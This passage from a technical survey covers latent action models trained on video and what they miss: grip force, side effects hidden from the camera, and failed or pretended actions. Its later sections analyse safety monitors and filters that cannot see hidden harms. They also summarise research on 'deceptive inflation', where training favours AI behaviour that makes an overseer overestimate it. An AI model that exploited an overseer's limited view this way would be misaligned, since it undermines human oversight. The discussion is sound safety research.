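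CausalDreamer needs a recorded action and a reward for every step, which household video lacks. Even with both, an effect can be relevant to the reward without being wanted. If the reward counts only how far the mug moved, the spill belongs with the controllable things that don't affect the reward. But if the reward also penalises spills, the spill is grouped with the slide, because both now help to predict the reward.

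## Contact and force

Suppose the person with the head-mounted camera pinches a ceramic mug and holds it still, first with a force of 5 newtons on each side and then with 20. The mug is so stiff that its wall bends by far less than a pixel. If the mug hides the fingertips, the two pairs of frames can be identical. The inverse dynamics model takes only frames as input, so it then gives both grips the same code.

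Friction explains why such different forces can look alike. A full mug with a mass of half a kilogram weighs $mg = 4.9$ newtons. If $N$ is the squeeze on each side and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, friction can carry at most $\mu N$ on each side, so the mug stays up when

$$2\mu N \ge mg, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

For $\mu = 0.5$, the minimum grip force is 4.9 newtons. Below that, the mug slips and the camera records the slip. Any stronger grip holds the mug equally still until it cracks, because the opposing squeezes on its two sides cancel out.

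But a robot has to choose one force. If half of the labelled examples for this code have a grip of 5 newtons and half have 20, a decoder that minimizes squared error will output 12.5. That is fine for the mug but may crush a paper cup. A decoder that also receives the camera image could learn to hold paper cups more gently, but only from robot recordings, because the human video does not record force.

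*ACTS* (2026) describes a world model that predicts both camera images and the images from a soft touch sensor. One version received only the sensor's movements as actions, and another also received changes in force. Including force as an input changed the accuracy of the predicted camera images by at most 0.3 dB, which was never statistically significant, so a loss on camera frames would hardly have distinguished the two versions. The average accuracy of the predicted touch images also changed little, by at most 0.6 dB, but in one test clip where the sensor pressed against a block, only the version with force predicted the imprint.

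### A code that includes touch

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, built codes that do include touch. Their robot has two arms with two-finger grippers. Each of the four fingertips has a soft sensor that measures how its surface deforms at 700 points, 30 times a second. One camera sits at the wrist and another overlooks the workspace. All four tasks depend on contact:

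| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Cucumber peeling | The robot removes three complete, thick strips and puts each one down |
| Egg flipping | The robot turns a fried egg over in the pan with a spatula |
| Celery cutting | The knife severs the stalk completely (scored for each cut) |
| Plate wiping | No marks remain on the plate |

The team guided the arms by hand to record 150 demonstrations of each task, then tested every trained policy in 20 trials per task. Each celery trial contains six or seven cuts.

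In their method, ILA, an encoder receives about four seconds of recorded joint commands and touch readings, together with camera images from the start of that period. It compresses them into a code of 32 vectors with 128 numbers each. A decoder then has to reconstruct both the commands and the touch readings from the code alone. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{commands}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{touch}}.$$

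The second term rewards the code for recording how the fingertips deform, even when the camera image doesn't change. When the robot is running, a policy predicts the code from current images and touch readings, and the decoder turns the code into joint commands.

ILA learns its codes from recorded robot commands and touch readings, which household video lacks, so it is not a latent action model. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about codes trained on video.

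To find out what touch adds to the code, Zheng and colleagues trained a second encoder without it and fitted linear probes to both. The probes had to recover a stand-in for force, or force proxy. This adds up the sideways deformations $d_x$ and $d_y$ at all points $p$ of a fingertip and takes the length of the result:

$$g = \Big\lVert \sum_p \big(d_x(p),\, d_y(p)\big) \Big\rVert.$$

The proxy is in the sensor's own units, not newtons. On ten held-out recordings of cucumber peeling, adding touch to the code reduced the probe's error from 3.548 to 0.195, but slightly raised the error for the joint commands, from 0.0676 to 0.0837.

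The low error is not surprising, since the encoder receives the touch readings as input. The high error is more informative because that code came from a complete record of the robot's commands, yet a linear probe still could not recover the force from it with comparable accuracy. A code trained on video has no commands, but it does have the later frame, where a torn strip of peel might give a hint of the force, so the 3.548 doesn't set a limit for video-trained codes.

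The proxy also does not measure the squeeze in the mug example. At both 5 and 20 newtons, each side of the grip carries half the mug's weight, so the sideways pull on the fingertips would be about the same. The proxy mainly captures the load that reaches the fingers through a tool, such as the cucumber's resistance against the peeler. In another test, closer to the comparison of the two grips, the team scaled the touch readings down while keeping the commands and images fixed, and the codes shifted visibly in a two-dimensional plot. ILA can therefore give the same movement different codes when the contact differs.

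Leaving touch out of the code also hurt performance, even though the policy received touch readings as input in both versions. For this test, Zheng and colleagues used a policy built on π0.5, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Success with touch in the code | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cucumber peeling | 50% | 20% |
| Celery cutting | 37% | 10% |

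The drop is 30 points on peeling and 27 on cutting. The peeling result compares 10 successes with 4, so chance may account for some of the difference. The cutting result is more reliable because each version was tested on at least 120 cuts.

The decoder sends the robot only joint commands, and the code without touch represents those slightly better, so it is not obvious why including touch helps. The benefit probably comes from training, because a policy that has to predict a code with touch in it must learn how the contact will develop. Predicting this is difficult even for ILA. When its policies predicted the codes before the movement, the error in the force proxy on peeling was between 2.6 and 2.8, far above the 0.195 for codes inferred from recorded touch.

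Zheng and colleagues also put the objects back in place and replayed the commands from a successful demonstration. The replay flipped the egg every time but succeeded in only 40% of peeling trials, 46% of cuts and 50% of wiping trials. The cucumbers and celery were new pieces of similar size, which may explain some of the failures, but the wiping trials used the same plate. Evidently, differences in position that are barely visible on camera can determine whether a sponge presses on a plate or only passes over it.

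### Predicting touch as well as pictures

Several recent systems predict future touch or force, much as a forward dynamics model predicts future images. Most are world action models, which predict future video and the robot's next commands together. *HiTac-WAM* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *TacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also forecast what fingertip sensors will measure, while *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the readings of a force sensor at the robot's wrist. *ForceLDM* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to anticipate both future force and visible motion without generating video.

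Each team compared its system with a policy that used only cameras and one that also received touch or force data. The table gives average success rates for real robots on tasks such as wiping boards, grasping potato chips and inserting plugs.

| Study | Cameras only | Touch or force as input | Touch or force also predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 31.1% | 40.0% | 61.1% |
| He and colleagues | 48.75% | 56.25% | 73.75% |
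| Tang and colleagues | 41.1% | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 31.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% |

In every row, predicting touch brings a larger gain than using the sensor reading only as an input. This fits the ILA ablation, where adding touch as an input did not make up for leaving it out of the code. But the columns differ in more than touch. In the last row, for example, the policy that takes touch as an input has a different design from TacWAM. Jin and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier model that predicts touch, and it reached only 37.5%, so predicting touch is not enough by itself.

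The HiTac-WAM experiment bears most directly on the difference between pictures and contact. Its base model generates a short series of commands and a video of the expected result. The process is random, so repeating it gives different candidates. Their videos may all show a well-aligned gripper, even though one set of commands would miss the chip and another would let it slip. For each candidate, HiTac-WAM predicts whether the fingertips will make contact, how their surfaces will deform and how likely a slip is.

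Xue and colleagues generated four candidates at a time and compared two ways of choosing among them, with 90 trials each. Choosing by the progress visible in the predicted video gave a success rate of 35.6%, little better than the 31.1% for a single candidate. Adding the touch forecasts raised the rate to 61.1%. The forecasts also draw on recent touch readings, which the visual ranking did not have, so the two methods differ in more than the kind of prediction they use.

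He et al. checked whether extra human help could explain their results. Their full system compares predicted with measured force during a movement and corrects the robot's commands. It learned to do this from 20 human interventions per task and reached 85%, while the camera-only policy reached 53.75% with the same number.

ForceLDM allows a comparison of visible motion with force. During training, a teacher network receives future force readings and future optical flow, and the policy learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features from current observations. Tang and colleagues changed what the teacher received:

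| Future signal in training | USB insertion | Box flipping | VGA plugging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible motion | 92% | 60% | 60% | 70.7% |
| Force | 84% | 90% | 30% | 68.0% |
| Both | 92% | 95% | 85% | 90.7% |

Visible motion helped more with aligning a plug, force helped more with keeping pressure on a box, and neither replaced the other. A latent action code trained on video gets a training signal like visible motion, but none like force.

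In *ContactWorld*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the sensory data while keeping the training method and planner fixed, and found smaller benefits. Across 12 simulated tasks, a world model that used three-dimensional point clouds succeeded 32.1% of the time. Adding a map of the forces on the fingertips raised this to 36.1%, but adding images of the sensor surface or of its depth lowered it to about 30%. The force map raised success at removing a loose lid from 15.8% to 37.5%, but didn't help in a search for a hidden object. A trial counted as a success if the gripper and the object ended close to their target positions, so the benchmark didn't penalize plans for pressing too hard, which is one of the main reasons to care about force.

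### When force shows in the picture

The steady ceramic mug is an extreme case, because force often has visible effects. A paper cup buckles under a firm grip, and a fingertip pressed against a table flattens and turns pale. A slip shows that the grip was too weak. People lean back and slow down when they lift something heavy. Force can also be audible, as in a hard knock, and most internet video has sound, but a model that compares only frames doesn't receive it.

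*VISTA* (2026) makes the strongest version of this reply, arguing that the limitation comes from what cameras usually watch and not from vision itself. Its robot has a soft gripper that bends on contact, and a camera tracks the bending. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) reports an average error of 0.91 newtons when force is estimated from the gripper's visible deformation, compared with 4.20 from its motor current. The smaller error is easily low enough to distinguish a grip of 5 newtons from one of 20. But the method depends on seeing the gripper deform, so it doesn't work for a rigid gripper or a hidden hand.

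If an object stays dented after contact, a camera can capture evidence of the force applied. In *Single-View RGB-D Force-Deformation Estimation for Robotic Manipulation of Elasto-Plastic Materials*, Sun, van Hilten and Niu (2026) pressed a robot's tool straight down into a soft material that keeps its dents. A depth camera recorded the surface before and after, much as a latent action model compares two frames. A small network estimated the force from the dent's volume with a typical error of 1.86 newtons, and explained 44% of the variance in force. It had only 52 training examples at four force levels, so more data might improve the estimate. The method needs a lasting dent, so it would not work on a rigid object such as a ceramic mug.

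Whole-body effort gives a coarser estimate of force. *Vision-Language Models for Occupational Physical Exposure Assessment* (2026) studies people who handle boxes at work and reports typical errors of about 4.7 to 11 newtons per hand, depending on the direction of the force. The method needs only ordinary video and the mass of the box. The mass adds important information that the video can lack, because a closed box looks the same full or empty. Errors near 11 newtons would make it hard to tell 5 newtons from 20.

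Another approach reconstructs how the hand and object move and looks for contact forces that would produce that motion. *HOForce* (2026) does this with video from one depth camera and compares its estimates with force-sensor readings. Its force evaluation assumes a friction coefficient of 1.5 between finger and object. With that value, the minimum grip for the half-kilogram mug would be 1.6 newtons instead of 4.9, but the mug's motion would still not be enough to determine how much harder the hand was squeezing. Such a method needs other information to determine the grip force, such as the shape of the fingertips or typical human habits.

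Related work estimates pressure directly from how the hand looks. *EgoPHI* (2026) describes earlier systems that did this for a hand on a flat surface and extends the idea to first-person images of two hands handling objects with moving parts.

These methods show that frames sometimes contain usable information about force, but a latent action model may still leave it out of the code. The estimators for soft grippers and dents are trained on measured forces, whereas a latent action model is trained only to predict the later frame. A small dent changes few of that frame's pixels.

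Like action labels, measured or estimated forces could serve as extra training targets for the code. Until recently there was little human data for this. He et al. kept force out of their video generator because no large video collections with synchronized force readings were available. *FACT* (2026) introduces EgoForce, a dataset with 2,000 hours of human manipulation and calibrated touch readings. That is less than a twentieth of DreamDojo's video collection, but it may be enough to add force to codes learned mainly from video.

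### Gentle and damaging contact

Giving 5-newton and 20-newton grips the same code is a safety problem if anyone uses the codes to check a robot's movements in advance. An automatic monitor can only block both grips or neither. A person who decodes the code into a predicted picture sees an intact mug in both cases. Jin and colleagues point out that a brittle object can look unchanged while the force on it becomes unsafe. By the time a crack is visible, the object is already damaged. Similarly, if a robot grips a person's arm too hard, the bruise may take hours to appear.

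Human video makes the mistake more likely. People usually handle eggs and other people gently, so the clips behind a code may show only gentle contact. A monitor that approves the code based on those clips also approves whatever force the decoder adds. The decoder learned its forces from robot recordings, perhaps with sturdier objects. In HiTac-WAM, visual ranking barely improved the choice of commands, which suggests that inspecting predicted pictures would not help much.

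Touch readings during the movement can catch some of these errors. The full HiTac-WAM system compares its touch forecast with what the fingertips measure. If the two disagree for several steps in a row, the robot retreats to a safe position and plans again. This happened in 18 of 90 trials. Xue and colleagues inspected the recordings and found a real problem in 16 of those trials, 12 of which ended with the robot completing the task. Another 21 trials failed without triggering a retreat, but at most three involved a problem the check should have caught.

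A simpler safeguard is to set a fixed force limit in the robot's motor controller, which works whatever the codes contain. But a limit that lets the robot lift a full ceramic mug may be far too high for a potato chip, so the controller also needs information about what the robot is holding.

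## Side effects the camera does not see

When the wearer slides the mug along the shelf, a spoon behind the mug drops off the far side. The wearer's camera faces the mug and misses the fall, though a second camera behind the shelf would have recorded it. If the fall leaves no trace in the two frames, no inverse dynamics model can include it in the latent action code.

### The information limit

Let $E$ stand for whether the spoon falls. The mutual information $I(E; X)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $E$ on average. An inverse dynamics model computes the code $Z$ from two frames, perhaps with some random noise that has nothing to do with the spoon. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

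$$I(E; Z) \le I(E;\, o_t, o_{t+1}).$$

In words, a computation on the frames can lose information about the spoon but cannot add any. If the frames look the same whether or not the spoon falls, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too. A longer code or a deeper network makes no difference. Giving a monitor the earlier frame along with the code doesn't help either, since both come from the same two frames.

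Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply the same reasoning to safety filters, programs that check a robot's proposed action against an encoder's compressed description of the scene. Two scenes that produce the same camera image get the same description, so the filter must make the same decision about any given action in both. They also point out that a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped from the image, but no encoder can recover information that the image never contained.

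### A spoon that falls one time in five

Suppose the wearer slides the mug 1,000 times, the spoon falls in 200 of these slides, and the frames give no sign of which ones. A monitor that reads the codes cannot distinguish those 200 slides from the rest. Even given the overall rate, it can at best assign each slide a 20% chance of a fall.

If the monitor flags every slide, it catches all 200 falls but raises 800 false alarms, or four for each fall caught. Flagging half the slides at random gives the same ratio, with 100 falls caught and 400 false alarms. Flagging every slide is worthwhile only if a missed fall is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

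Mootz and colleagues prove a general version of this. They group similar descriptions and actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that blocks every unsafe action in the data must refuse at least this fraction of the safe ones. Here all 1,000 slides are in one cell, so the overlap is 100%.

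Now suppose knocking the spoon usually makes the mug jolt visibly. The mug jolts in 180 of the 200 slides with a fall and in 80 of the 800 without one. The chance of a fall is then 180 in 260, or 69%, after a jolt and 20 in 740, or about 3%, without one. Knowing whether the mug jolted removes about half of the uncertainty about a fall, 0.36 of 0.72 bits.

This improvement depends on the shelf. Suppose someone lays a rubber mat on it, so that knocking the spoon no longer jolts the mug. The mug now catches on the edge of the mat one in ten times it is slid, whether or not the spoon falls.

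| Monitor | Falls caught | Falls missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Flags everything | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Flags jolts, bare shelf | 180 | 20 | 80 |
| Flags jolts, shelf with mat | 20 | 180 | 80 |

On the mat, a monitor that still uses the old percentages assigns a 3% chance of a fall to slides without a jolt, although the true chance is 20%. A monitor with no cue does better because it correctly assigns 20%. Even on the bare shelf, a code with a tight bottleneck may omit the jolt, because a jolt changes few pixels for a short time.

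Checking before the movement is even harder, because the later frame does not exist yet. The 20% figure also comes from a person's sliding movements, and a robot that pushes harder or faster may knock the spoon off more often.

### Four ways an effect can escape

The spoon is hidden behind something, but a side effect can also be missing from the frames for other reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy.

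| Where the effect is | Example at the shelf | What could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the frame | The mug pushes a row of jars, and the last one falls off the end | A wider view or a second camera |
| Behind something | The spoon drops behind the mug | A camera on the other side |
| After the second frame | The mug leaves a jar rocking, and it tips over two seconds later | A longer interval between frames |
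| In a property without appearance | The hot mug warms a bottle of medicine next to it | A temperature sensor |

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes a similar distinction for agents in general. An agent may observe a side effect fully, partly or not at all, depending on its sensors and how it represents the world. The paper also distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect. A camera behind the shelf would let the agent observe what happens there but would not help it recognise the result as a side effect.

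Hidden effects can matter long after the action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, simulated a kitchen in which early steps, such as leaving the stove on or the kettle filled, determine whether later ones are possible, often without any immediate visible sign. They measured the share of a robot's failures that came from plans its world model had rated highly. This share was 31.5% for a model trained mainly to reconstruct what its sensors observe, and 18.4% for the best of the other standard designs.

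### Hiding the robot and hiding the object

Fechner and colleagues tested MaskLAM, which counts prediction error only inside the agent's outline, by covering part of the simulated body with a grey rectangle. They kept the rectangle in the same position in every frame of a clip and removed the covered part from the outline. The rectangle's area ranged from 0 to 75% of the box around the body. With the masked loss, a linear probe's error in predicting the command stayed nearly flat over this range. When the loss covered the whole picture, the error more than doubled.

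Their explanation, which follows from the linear model, is that covering the body reduces the visible change the agent causes but not the background's variance. A loss on the whole picture therefore shifts the code further toward the background.

The test hides part of the agent rather than a side effect. A running cheetah's limbs move together, so the visible ones probably reveal much of what the covered ones are doing, just as the jolt revealed the fall. But a spoon hidden behind a mug could move without any related change in what the camera sees.

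Zhou and Zhang hid the object instead. In their simulated task Occluded Push, a robot arm has to push an object to within 5 centimetres of a goal, but a screen may be in the way. The same camera image can follow a push that hits the object, misses it or moves it to another hidden position. They compared several world models, each of which a planner used to choose pushes:

| World model | Success |
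|---|---|
| Trained mainly to reconstruct observations | 47.8% |
| Best of the other standard designs, which plans by predicted value | 65.1% |
| Trained to separate hidden outcomes | 74.6% |

The last model, Zhou and Zhang's own, simulates several different pushes from the same moment during training. A loss moves the predicted futures apart if the object ends up in different places, even when the images would look alike, and together if the outcome is the same. Without the training examples that look alike but end differently, the success rate fell to 67.5%.

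These results are compatible with the information limit because the models receive more information than two frames contain. They keep a memory of earlier observations, in which the object may have been visible, and they receive the robot's true commands. The best one also learned from the object's hidden position, which the simulator supplied during training. Household video includes neither commands nor hidden positions, and a latent action model that compares two frames has no memory. Zhou and Zhang did not give the hidden positions to the competing models, so some of the 9.5-point lead may come from having those positions rather than from how the loss uses them.

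### More cameras

A second camera behind the shelf would supply the missing information if the inverse model received its frames. But the two main methods that train latent action codes on several views use the extra cameras for something else.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MVP-LAM*, train on synchronised video of the same scene from different positions. The inverse model infers a code $z^{(1)}_t$ from the first camera's frames, and the forward model has to use it to predict the second camera's later frame:

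$$\big\lVert o^{(2)}_{t+1} - \mathrm{FDM}(o^{(2)}_t, z^{(1)}_t) \big\rVert^2.$$

Training also swaps the cameras' roles and includes the usual prediction within each view. The aim is to remove what is specific to one camera, such as its motion, and keep the action that both recorded. On Bridge V2, a linear probe predicting the robot's command from the codes had an error of 0.73 of the variance. Leaving out either the prediction across views or the human video raised the error to at least 0.91. In one set of simulated tasks, policies pretrained on the codes succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 39.6% for UniVLA, the model that MVP-LAM modifies.

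If the second camera is behind the shelf, the loss has opposite effects on the two cameras' codes. It rewards the first camera's code for recording any visible cue to the fall, such as the jolt, because the cue helps predict the second camera's later frame. But the second camera's code also has to predict the first camera's later frame, where the spoon never appears, so capacity used on the spoon doesn't help with that prediction. Each code still comes from one camera's frames, so the information limit applies to each camera separately.

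*Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) introduces VILA, a method that pulls codes together when the recorded commands behind them are similar, whichever camera supplied the frames. This makes policies much less sensitive to camera position. On a real pick-and-place task filmed from three new positions, the robot succeeded in 63% of trials, against 3% with a standard image encoder. But the same command can produce one slide that knocks the spoon off and another that doesn't. VILA's loss then pulls the codes for the two slides together, even if the camera recorded the fall.

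An inverse model given both cameras' frames at once would avoid this limitation, because its code could use everything either camera recorded. But this approach requires filming the shelf from both sides, and most internet video shows a scene from only one position at a time.

### Longer windows and memory

A longer interval between the two frames can capture the jar tipping over two seconds after the slide, but the code then also has to cover everything else that happens in those two seconds. A longer interval doesn't help with the spoon, because it remains out of view on the floor behind the shelf.

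A history of frames can contain information that two frames lack, such as an earlier view of the spoon. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-only filter for a wheeled robot to imitate a filter that has full information about the scene. The camera-only filter can use only what a short image history shows, such as how a nearby person moves while in view.

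If the wearer's camera recorded the spoon at the edge of the shelf before the mug blocked the view, a monitor that remembered the spoon could assign a higher risk before the slide than it would for an empty shelf. After the slide, the monitor's memory would still place the spoon on the shelf, and nothing in the new frames would correct it.

Current video models have trouble even with processes whose outcome is predictable. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests whether generated water keeps pouring and generated ice keeps melting when the camera turns away, an object blocks the view or the light goes off. It found that models could fail to continue the process independently of what the camera showed. *World Observer* (2026) finds weaknesses in several remedies. Models that generate the unseen part may drift to a plausible but wrong state, methods that rely on memory are limited to what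 the camera recorded earlier, and explicit simulation needs a model of each object. The paper proposes generating a panoramic video alongside the ordinary one to keep track of events outside the frame, though for a real shelf the panorama would still be a guess about the spoon.

The wearer may eventually walk around the shelf and see the spoon on the floor. Because the spoon first appears there during a turn of the head, and including it helps predict the new view, training pushes the code for that turn to include the spoon. The code for the slide stays the same. To connect the spoon's fall to the slide, a system would have to remember where the spoon was and work out which of the actions since then could have moved it.

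### Other sensors

Even a perfect view does not reveal properties that have no visible appearance, such as temperature. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety filter could take over and lift the pan to keep the wax below 72°C. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added.

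They also estimated how much of the uncertainty about overheating each kind of image removes. Colour images removed 22% and infrared images 80%. The 22% probably comes from wax that has visibly begun to melt, a cue like the jolt. The accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, so accuracy can be high even when a camera's images reveal little about a danger.

A third version of the filter received only colour images, but its world model had to predict infrared images during training. The colour images still removed only about 15% of the uncertainty, because training on infrared adds no information to a colour image. Yet this version lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had probably learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, which is true at any temperature. But it could not learn when to act, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared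 camera.

Training with extra sensors can therefore improve a robot's response to a danger its camera cannot measure. However, all these world models learned from recorded robot actions, and ordinary video includes neither action records nor infrared images.

### Rules and penalties defined on codes

A rule that blocks certain codes can't distinguish a slide that knocks the spoon off from one that doesn't, and making the rule stricter doesn't change this. A second experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates the problem. A robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this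 mistake once.

The researchers then adjusted both monitors to let through only about 12% of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, each allowed 14% of pouring movements. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the monitor with touch allowed 60% and the camera-only monitor allowed 18%. The camera-only monitor was just as safe only because it also blocked most harmless movements.

A side-effect penalty, which lowers an agent's score for changes the task doesn't require, also can't detect a side effect that is missing from the descriptions of the world it compares. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalizing an agent when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. It predicts that a built-in penalty of this kind will be more reliable than teaching an agent through human oversight. But if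 the penalty compares latent action codes, the agent receives the same penalty for a slide whether or not the spoon falls.

Such a penalty can even make the outcome worse. Suppose a robot can either slide the mug at once or first move the spoon to a safe place in full view. Moving the spoon is a visible change, so it gets its own code and may be penalised, whereas sliding the mug and knocking the spoon off behind it adds no penalty. A robot that learns to minimise the penalty would therefore slide the mug at once.

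Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the corresponding problem for human feedback. A person compares recordings of an AI system's behaviour but observes only part of what happened, and training then favours whatever the person prefers. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the person gives to a sequence $s'$ after observing $o$, training maximises the average of

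$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

where $O(s)$ is what the person observes of $s$. This is the value the events appear to have.

In the shelf example, suppose a successful slide earns 10 points, a fallen spoon subtracts 40, and the time spent moving the spoon first subtracts 1. Moving the spoon first is then worth 9 points, while sliding at once is worth $10 - 0.2 \times 40 = 2$ on average. An overseer who correctly assumes a 20% risk prefers the robot that moves the spoon first. An overseer who assumes a 1% risk values sliding at once at 9.6 and prefers that. The preference switches at an assumed risk of 2.5%.

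Lang and colleagues call the result in the second case deceptive inflation, in which the policy scores better than the truly best one because it leads the overseer to overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, if nothing is behind the mug but the overseer is suspicious, the robot may learn to pull the mug forward after every slide to show the empty space. Lang and colleagues prove that if the truly best policy does not also look best, and the same events always produce the same observations, then any policy that does look best has at least one of these failures.

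The analysis assumes that the AI system observes everything. A robot whose camera cannot see the spoon cannot deliberately hide a particular fall. But training would still favour the direct slide, because the feedback depends only on what the overseer sees.

Correcting for the overseer's limited view helps only in part. Suppose the training system knows that the overseer assumes a 20% risk of a fall and values a direct slide at 2. The overseer could value a clean slide at 10 and one with a fall at −30, since $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$, or could value both at 2, which would mean a fallen spoon doesn't matter. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain no matter how much feedback the system receives. In a small experiment, ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in four cases, and allowing for the limited view corrected three of them. Showing the overseer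 some falls from behind the shelf could establish how much a fall matters, but it would not reveal when one happens out of sight.

An overseer who decodes the robot's codes into pictures has the same limited view as the camera and also misses anything the code dropped. A monitor can recover what the code dropped by using the camera images directly. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared a safety filter that used the world model's own description with two alternatives, one that also trained the world model on safety labels and one that added a separate encoder trained only on those labels. At the same limit on missed dangers, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

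To keep the spoon from falling, the robot would have to look behind the mug before pushing it. A penalty defined on the codes gives it no reason to look, because looking takes time and the penalty is the same whether or not the spoon falls.

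## Failed, feigned and accidental actions

Even if cameras all round the shelf record everything that moves, the frames may not show what the wearer was trying to do. The mug may slide because the wearer is making room for a plate, or because the wearer's hand accidentally bumped it while reaching for the sugar. The table compares five short scenes. The letters stand for the codes that a latent action model might plausibly assign from one pair of frames.

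| What happens | Intended effect | Visible change | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer slides the mug | A clear space | Hand and mug move right | A |
| The wearer's hand catches the mug on the way to the sugar | Sugar in hand | Hand and mug move right | A |
| The wearer pushes, but dried syrup holds the mug | A clear space | Hand reaches the mug and stops | B |
| The wearer pretends to push, as a joke | Somebody is fooled | Hand reaches the mug and stops | B |
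| The wearer lifts the mug to a higher shelf | A clear space | Hand and mug move up | C |

The accident gets the same code as the deliberate slide, and the failed attempt gets the same code as the pretended one, while actions meant to clear the space get three different codes. Under the linear model, the slide may get no code if the wearer clears the space every morning. The codes correctly describe visible change, but a policy that learns from them how people clear shelves also learns to touch a mug and stop.

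### Clips filmed to order

Something-Something V2, which Ye and colleagues used to pretrain the human-video version of LAPA, contains thousands of clips of failed, feigned or accidental actions. The dataset has 220,847 short clips under 174 labels. Paid volunteers made the clips by acting out templates they were given, such as "Putting [something] into [something]", with objects they chose.

In Qualcomm's published list of labels for the dataset, which it distributes, 22 labels begin with "Pretending" and cover 20,718 clips, about 9% of the total. Another four begin with "Trying" or "Failing" and cover 2,269 clips, about 1%.

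| Action | Done | Pretended | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting something into something | 2,783 | 1,165 | 353 |
| Picking something up | 1,456 | 1,969 | no label |
| Opening something | 1,869 | 1,911 | no label |
| Closing something | 1,482 | 1,122 | no label |
| Attaching something to something | 1,227 | no label | 660 |
| Twisting something | 1,131 | 404, with failures | same label |
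| Wiping something off something | 873 | 490, with failures | same label |

*The "something something" video database* (2017) explains that the dataset includes pretended actions to stop neural networks from guessing an action from cues such as hand position. A network has to watch the object instead. *Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) compares the labels for closing a box and pretending to close it. The box starts open in both cases, but ends closed only when someone actually closes it. A latent action model can easily give these clips different codes, because the lid looks different in the later frame.

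The outcome separates them, but it doesn't separate a pretence from a failure, since the box stays open in both. For twisting and wiping, the dataset uses a single label for both pretending and failing. Clips with different labels can also look alike. A clip of two hands tugging at a plastic sheet could belong under "Pulling two ends of something but nothing happens" (643 clips) or under pretending to tear something that can't be torn (1,256). Water that lands beside a glass could be a missed pour (265) or a deliberate spill (240).

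The choice of frames also matters. In 1,176 clips, someone plugs something in and immediately pulls it out. A model that compares the start and end of such a clip has almost no change to encode.

The opposite problem is that motions with the same purpose and the same label can differ. According to the dataset's paper, "opening" looks drastically different for a door, a zipper and a bag. A robot needs different codes for these because it has to move differently for each, but then no code represents opening in general.

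The dataset is seriously limited as evidence about purpose because everyone in it is acting. A volunteer who "fails" to fit a book into a mug is deliberately following a template that describes this failure, and the spills are deliberate too. The labels record what people portrayed, and few of the accidents are real.

### Does a longer look reveal the purpose?

People usually work out what someone is trying to do by watching for longer. Someone whose mug is stuck pushes again or fetches a cloth, while someone pretending as a joke laughs and walks off. On this view, video contains information about purpose that pairs of frames lack.

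Early results on Something-Something V2 support part of this. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani et al., 2018) reports results for classifiers trained to pick the right label out of 174. With only the middle frame, a standard image network was right 13% of the time. Averaging its guesses over 48 frames gave 18%, and reading the same frames in order gave 32%. The best video model reached 51%. Qualcomm now reports scores of up to 91%, but doesn't say whether the correct label had to be the model's first guess. However, these classifiers learned from labels that name the pretence, which a latent action model doesn't get.

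Bayes' rule shows when a longer look helps. If $g$ is a purpose and $\tau$ is the behaviour in the video, then

$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid g)\,P(g).$$

When a hand has closed around a cup but not yet lifted it, the frames fit a real pick-up and a pretended one equally well, so the base rate $P(g)$ is the only basis for guessing which it is. Something-Something V2 has 1,969 clips of the pretence and 1,456 of the real action, so pretence is the better guess there, at 57%. In a kitchen, that guess would almost always be wrong. A second later, the frames show whether the cup has risen, and the base rate matters much less.

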